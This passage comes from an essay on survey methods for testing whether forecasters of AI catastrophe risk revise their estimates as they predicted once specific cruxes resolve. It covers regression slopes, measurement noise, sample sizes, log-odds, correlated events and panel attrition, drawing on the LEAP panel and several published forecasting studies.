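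Each model predicted the best score any AI system will have in March 2027 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the group's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. If the actual score is that high, FRI can ask the same four models the question again, if they are still available.

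## Survey designs that could detect an update

LEAP's panelists have now given risk estimates with and without assumptions about the pace of AI progress. To test whether the panelists update as predicted, researchers also need each person's probability for the crux and a second risk estimate soon after the crux is resolved. They then have to rule out other reasons an estimate might have changed.

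### One study from start to finish

Suppose a team recruits a few hundred people like Marta and uses her crux about an AI system running outside its operators' control. The study has four steps:

1. The team publishes the resolution rule, including what happens if people dispute the evidence.
2. Each panelist gives a risk estimate, the probability of a yes, and two conditional risk estimates, one for a yes and one for a no.
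3. Within a week or two of the resolution, the same people answer the risk question again in the same words.
4. The team compares each person's observed update with the predicted one.

Skeptics and concerned experts could choose the AI cruxes together, which would make the choice easier to trust. Bowes and colleagues' study of political rigidity, which included people on both sides, offers a model. They tested their materials on 2,012 people to remove statements and information sources that favoured one political side, and left the analysis to a moderator who had not published in support of any of the competing theories.

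For the last step, the team fits a straight line through the panelists' answers:

observed update = a + b × predicted update + error

The slope, b, is the main result. If it is 1, people who predicted a 5-point larger change did, on average, change by 5 points more. If it is 0, people's predictions were unrelated to how much they changed. A slope of 0.5 means people made half the changes they had predicted, and a slope above 1 means that learning the answer affected them more than they had predicted. The constant, a, is the average change among people who predicted no change, so it captures other news that affected everyone equally.

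The line is most informative when some people predict a rise and others a fall. In the 2023 collaboration, Kim said a yes on the METR crux would raise their risk estimate, and Ume said it would lower theirs. If both later moved as predicted, a general change in mood could not explain both changes.

Noise in the predictions makes the slope too low. Suppose the panelists' true predicted updates have a standard deviation of 4 points, but each recorded prediction also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, because people round, hurry or misread. Even if everyone updates perfectly, the expected slope is

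4² / (4² + 3²) = 16 / 25 = 0.64

This is close to the 59% that Tetlock reported for his foxes, but here it reflects only careless answers.

Noise in the starting estimate can have the opposite effect. If Marta types 3% by mistake instead of 5%, her predicted update after a yes becomes 11 points instead of 9. If she ignores the yes and later answers 5%, she appears to have moved up by 2 points, so her mistake has increased both her predicted and her observed update. With the same standard deviations as before, but with all the noise in the starting estimate, a panel that ignored the answer would have an expected slope of 9/25, or 0.36.

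The team can avoid this second problem by leaving the stated starting estimate out of the prediction. For anyone whose numbers are consistent, the predicted update after a yes is

(1 − P(C)) × (P(U|C) − P(U|not C))

For Marta this is 0.75 × 12 = 9 points, whatever starting estimate she entered. To correct for the remaining noise, the team can ask for the predictions twice, a few weeks apart, and divide the slope by the correlation between the two sets (for example, 0.64). This correction will be too small if people remember their first answers and repeat them, including any mistakes.

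### How many people the study needs

Before recruiting anyone, the team should check that it could detect an update of the size it expects. For a change in the average estimate of people who answer twice, the usual formula is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) · σ / δ)²

Here n is the number of people, δ is the average change the team wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of individual changes. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

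If σ were 10 points, for example, the 2023 collaboration's 22 people could detect an average change of about 6 points, and the 264 people in LEAP's matched sample could detect one of about 1.7 points. Biosecurity experts predicted a rise of 1.2 points, from 0.3% to 1.5%, if AI matched the best virologists. A panel would need about 545 people to detect a change that small.

Estimating the slope can take more or fewer people than this, depending on how much the predictions differ. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 4 points and individual answers scatter around the line by 10 points, it takes 196 people to distinguish a slope of 1 from a slope of 0.5. If the standard deviation of the predictions is only 1 point, it takes 3,136. A team with a limited budget might therefore do better to recruit people who expect a crux to matter to them than to recruit more people at random.

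Testing for differences between camps, such as whether worried experts update less than unworried ones, is harder still. If the difference is as small as the one Bowes and colleagues found between conservatives and liberals, about a twentieth of a standard deviation, the team would need about 6,300 people in each camp by the same reasoning. A 264-person panel split evenly between the camps could detect only a difference of about a third of a standard deviation or more.

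### A measured example from a public event

All of these numbers depend on σ, and few measurements of it exist for AI risk. One comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a study of how people's estimates changed over about an hour at a Harvard University event on 11 March 2026.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent 13 minutes presenting the case that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

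Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges. Eighty-nine people answered both times.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised | Unchanged | Lowered | Average change |
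|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

(One attendee who had heard nothing about the subject appears only in the last row.)

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more, as one would expect if more of the talk was new to them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain the newcomers' larger rise. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it may not be meaningful.

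The design cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the setting. There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when someone shaken by the talk might have decided that they had known very little before it. Nobody predicted their own reaction, so the study has no predicted updates to compare with the observed ones.

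It gives a rough value for σ, the standard deviation of individual changes. For the average to rise by about 6 points when 29 people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed put, σ must have been at least about 11 points. Among the ten self-described experts, the figure was roughly 8 points.

Those people started near 50%, so they could move far in either direction. The median LEAP expert puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 5% and cannot lower that by 11 points, so the right σ for LEAP may be much smaller. Detecting a 1.2-point change would take about 660 people if σ is 11 but only 22 if it is 2. FRI could get a better figure for σ from the 65 forecasters who estimated outbreak risk before and after learning the results of the novice biology trial.

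The Harvard survey's ranges would also be far too wide for LEAP. The lowest covers everything under 5%, so a biosecurity expert whose forecast rose from 0.3% to 1.5% would appear not to have changed it.

### Percentage points or log-odds

Even with exact answers, percentage points understate changes among people with low estimates, which is why Rosenberg and colleagues ranked cruxes on a logarithmic scale. For updates, the team can measure changes in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. Under Bayes' rule, people who start from different estimates but agree on how strongly a piece of evidence points towards catastrophe should all move by the same amount in log-odds, though by different amounts in percentage points.

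| Change in estimate | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 0.3% to 1.5% | 1.2 | 1.62 |
| 15% to 18% | 3 | 0.22 |

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% looks large on this scale. Suppose individual changes in log-odds have a standard deviation of 2, so that people's odds often rise or fall sevenfold without good reason. The required sample under the formula is still only 12 people, although the formula is unreliable for samples that small.

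But log-odds also magnify careless answers about tiny probabilities. A change from 0.01% to 0.05% counts about as much as the change the biosecurity experts predicted. An answer of 0% has no log-odds, so the team has to replace it with some small number, and the choice of number can affect the result. A team should publish results on both scales and say in advance which one it will use for its main test.

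### Why more panelists cannot replace more events

The sample-size formula treats each person's change as independent of everyone else's, but panelists all live through the same events. If an AI company has a bad accident in the week when Marta's crux resolves, the accident may raise hundreds of estimates at once, and recruiting more people will not average out that shared change.

If news unrelated to the crux typically moves the whole panel up or down by 2 points, the error in the average change for 264 people with a σ of 10 is about 2.1 points instead of 0.6. With 10,000 people, it is still 2.0. The smallest change that a panel of 264 could reliably detect rises from 1.7 points to about 6, which is what the simple formula gave for 22 people.

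With ten separate events, the error would fall to about 0.7 points, but only if the other news around each event was unrelated. AI cruxes often depend on the same underlying progress. If the errors for each pair of events have a correlation of 0.5, ten events reduce the error less than two independent events would. A team that wants many cruxes should choose different kinds, such as a laboratory trial, a law and a cyberattack, rather than ten programming benchmarks.

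Randomizing when panelists answer can help detect the effect of a single event. In LEAP's Wave 8, METR published its measurement of Anthropic's Mythos model three days before the survey closed. FRI could compare the people who answered before and after that date, but those who answer at the last minute may differ from those who answer promptly. If FRI had assigned each panelist a random day to answer, the two groups would otherwise have differed only by chance, and any gap between them would be better evidence of the measurement's effect. This design works best for sudden news, because if rumours had been circulating for weeks, both groups would already have reacted.

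The team can also add comparison questions about risks that the crux should not affect, such as the risk that a volcanic eruption kills a tenth of humanity. If Marta's estimates for AI and volcanoes both double after her crux resolves, she has probably become more pessimistic in general or started using the scale differently. Comparison questions cannot remove the effect of other news about AI. Most of the better-known threats are also poor choices, because AI could plausibly change the risk of nuclear war or a pandemic, and an update about AI might therefore change those estimates too.

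The strongest design for a single event controls when people learn the answer. The team tells a random half of the panel how the question resolved, asks everyone for a new risk estimate, and then tells the other half. Both halves have seen the same general news, so the gap between their estimates should come from learning the answer. FRI could have done this with the novice biology trial by asking a random half of its forecasters to answer again before seeing the results. That would also have shown how much forecasts drifted between the two surveys.

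Randomly timing the notice requires a larger panel, because comparing two halves takes four times as many people in total as comparing the same people before and after. With a σ of 10, a panel of 264 could detect a gap of about 3.4 points. The method also works less well if people hear the news elsewhere. If 40% of the waiting half already know the answer, the gap shrinks by about 40%, and learning the answer would have to move people by about 5.7 points for the study to detect it. An obscure test result is therefore a good candidate for this design, unlike a break-in that makes the front pages.

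### Checking movement without a crux

Researchers can also test whether people's estimates change sensibly over time, even when the cause of the changes is unknown. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) bases such a test on the idea that people who change their minds a lot should, on average, also become more certain.

They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For anyone who updates by Bayes' rule,

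expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

Marta's crux, for example, gives her a 25% chance of moving up 9 points and a 75% chance of moving down 3, so her expected movement is 0.25 × 0.09² + 0.75 × 0.03² = 0.0027. Her uncertainty is now 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. It would be 0.1204 after a yes and 0.0196 after a no, for a weighted average of 0.0448. Her uncertainty is therefore expected to fall by 0.0027, which equals her expected movement.

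The proof takes one line of algebra. If someone's estimate moves from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). A person cannot expect their own estimate to rise or fall, so the average of p − q is zero, and so is the average of the whole expression.

This is attractive for AI risk because the rule holds between any two dates. Nobody has to wait until 2100.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts that 3,408 people made between 2011 and 2014 about geopolitical events. The organisers had encouraged them to keep their forecasts up to date. The forecasts moved 20% more than the forecasters' growing certainty justified. This seems to be a lasting habit, because among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. The 593,218 forecasts cover only 291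 events, and people forecasting the same event react to the same news, so Augenblick and Rabin widened their margins of error.

A panel on AI risk would face a more severe form of this problem. When the starting estimate is 5%, the expression (2p − 1)(p − q) equals 0.9 times the rise in the estimate. If Marta's crux resolves yes and she moves to 14%, as she should, she shows large excess movement. If it resolves no, she shows too little movement. These effects cancel out over many separate events, but a whole panel that followed one crux would seem to overreact after a yes and underreact after a no.

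The changes may also be too small for the test. Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only when the squared movements add up to at least 3. Panelists who typically move by 5 points would need 1,200 changes to reach that total, and those who move by 1 point would need 30,000. Random errors in the answers also add to the apparent movement. An error with a standard deviation of 2 points in each of Marta's answers would raise her expected movement by 0.0008, or 30%, and make her appear to overreact.

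The test can detect panelists whose estimates jump around too much, but its most important limitation is that someone who ignores all the news can pass. A panelist who says 5% every month for ten years shows no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so the two quantities are equal. When a question resolves, researchers can add the outcome as a final belief of 0% or 100%, which may expose people who barely moved beforehand, but they cannot do this for a catastrophe in 2100.

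### Learning from forecast errors

In 2015, the economists Coibion and Gorodnichenko introduced another test, which does need the outcome. They checked whether the most recent forecast revision predicted the forecast error, which is the outcome minus the latest forecast.

Suppose a LEAP panelist raises their forecast of the year's cybercrime losses from $25 billion to $28 billion, and the FBI then reports $31 billion. The revision was in the right direction but too small. If outcomes regularly exceed the forecast after upward revisions and fall below it after downward ones, the regression has a positive slope, which means the forecaster underreacts to news. A negative slope means the forecaster overreacts, as when outcomes regularly fall short of the forecast after upward revisions.

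*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) applies this regression to 22 series of professional forecasts of measures such as growth, unemployment and interest rates. Individual forecasters usually overreacted, but the average forecast usually underreacted.

Individual forecasters can overreact to news while their average forecast underreacts, because they have different information. For example, two forecasters might each learn something that justifies a rise of 1 point, without hearing the other's news. Together, the two pieces of news justify a rise of 2 points. If each forecaster overreacts and raises their forecast by 1.5 points, the average also rises by 1.5, which is too little. LEAP's published averages and medians therefore cannot show whether its panelists overreact, and FRI would have to run the regression on individual answers.

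FRI could do this for questions about benchmarks or cybercrime, but it would take time. Bordalo and colleagues kept only forecasters with at least ten observations, and half of the panelists in their surveys contributed for 16 quarters or more. LEAP has committed to only three years of surveys. The regression can never include the risk estimates, because the forecast error for 2100 will be unknown. At best, it could show which panelists overreact to news when they forecast questions that can be scored. The persistence that Augenblick and Rabin found gives some reason to expect the same people to overreact on other questions, but nobody knows whether this extends to estimates of catastrophe.

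The overreaction in these studies seems to contradict Tetlock's finding that surprised experts changed their views too little. The strength of the evidence may explain part of the difference. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports an experiment and data from betting and financial markets in which people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. The everyday news behind most forecast revisions is weak evidence, while the collapse of a country is very strong evidence against the view that it was stable.

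If AI panelists behave the same way, a single slope for all cruxes could mislead. Suppose people move 1.5 points when they had correctly predicted 1, and 6 points when they had correctly predicted 9. The line through these two cases has a slope of 0.56, which suggests that people generally underreact, even though they overreacted to the weak crux. The team should estimate the slope separately for weak and strong cruxes.

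### Errors that come from using a panel

Surveying the same people each time avoids the main weakness of repeated cross-sections, but it can create other errors, including some caused by people dropping out. Of the 129 attendees who answered before the Harvard event, 40 (31%) did not complete the survey about an hour later. Even in a matched sample, the result won't hold for the original group if the people who left would have reacted differently. For example, if two-thirds of a panel stays and moves by 4 points, and the third that left would have moved by 1, the full panel's average change would have been 3 points.

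Murphy and colleagues reweight LEAP's answers by characteristics such as age and profession. To study updates, FRI could also reweight the people who stay so that their original risk estimates and predicted updates match those of the whole panel. That would help if worried people leave more often than others, but not if, among equally worried people, those who dislike changing their minds leave more often.

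Panelists who stay in the study may remember their earlier answers. *Intrinsic expectations persistence* (Fuhrer, 2019) found that forecasters in economic surveys respond gradually to new information and seem to anchor too much to their past forecasts. On an AI panel, anchoring to the old risk estimate would make updates too small, while remembering the predicted update could make the actual update match it exactly. For example, a panelist who predicted that her risk estimate would be 14% if a question resolved yes might later report 14% because she remembers that prediction. To measure this effect, researchers could ask a random half of the panel for conditional forecasts and the other half only for risk estimates. If the half that gave conditional forecasts later updates more, making those forecasts probably affected the result.

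Estimates that were too high or too low by chance also tend to move back toward the average, an effect called *regression to the mean*. If half of the variation in first answers is noise, people who start 10 points above the average should come down by about 5 points even if nothing happens. Bordalo and colleagues mention Fuhrer's related argument that professional forecasters above the consensus tend to revise downwards. This could happen because random error disappears or because forecasters learn from one another. At the Harvard event, by contrast, people's starting estimates did not significantly predict who changed their estimates. The simplest precaution is to ask for the starting estimate twice before the crux resolves and average the answers.

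A team may also have to change a question's wording. Murphy and colleagues dropped a LEAP question about the use of AI in school lessons from their analysis because too many people had misunderstood it. Kestin and Soares took their question from the AI Impacts survey but added the assumption that companies proceed largely unimpeded, and had people choose from ranges instead of writing in an answer. Partly for that reason, their attendees' median of about 50% is hard to compare with the researchers' 5%. A team can measure the effect of new wording by giving the old version to a random half of the panel and the new version to the other half for one wave before dropping the old one.

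Even after the team adjusts for having fewer independent events, correlated cruxes cause a problem because resolving one can make the conditional forecasts for the others out of date. Suppose Marta said at the start that a yes on the second crux would move her from 5% to 12%. If the first crux has since resolved yes and she is now at 14%, then going by her old forecast, a second yes would lower her estimate by 2 points. She may in fact expect it to raise her estimate to 18%. The team should ask for new conditional forecasts after every resolution and measure the next update against those.

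The hardest case is a panel that votes on the answer to its own crux, as LEAP plans to do when it chooses between slow, moderate and rapid progress in 2030. Suppose 55% vote for rapid progress, and the team treats that as the answer for everyone. The other 45% don't believe progress was rapid, so they have no reason to make the update they predicted for it. If they don't move and the 55% update exactly as they predicted, the slope will be about 0.55, even though every panelist has acted on their own beliefs.

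The team could instead use each panelist's own vote as the answer, but then cause and effect may be reversed. Someone who has become frightened of AI for other reasons may look back and judge progress to have been rapid. Showing panelists one another's forecasts, as LEAP does, makes this worse, because the same social influence could change both their votes and their risk estimates. A separate group of judges who never gave risk estimates could choose the scenario, using criteria written in 2026. Panelists who disagreed with the judges would still have little reason to update, so before revealing the verdict, the team should also ask each panelist which scenario they think came true.
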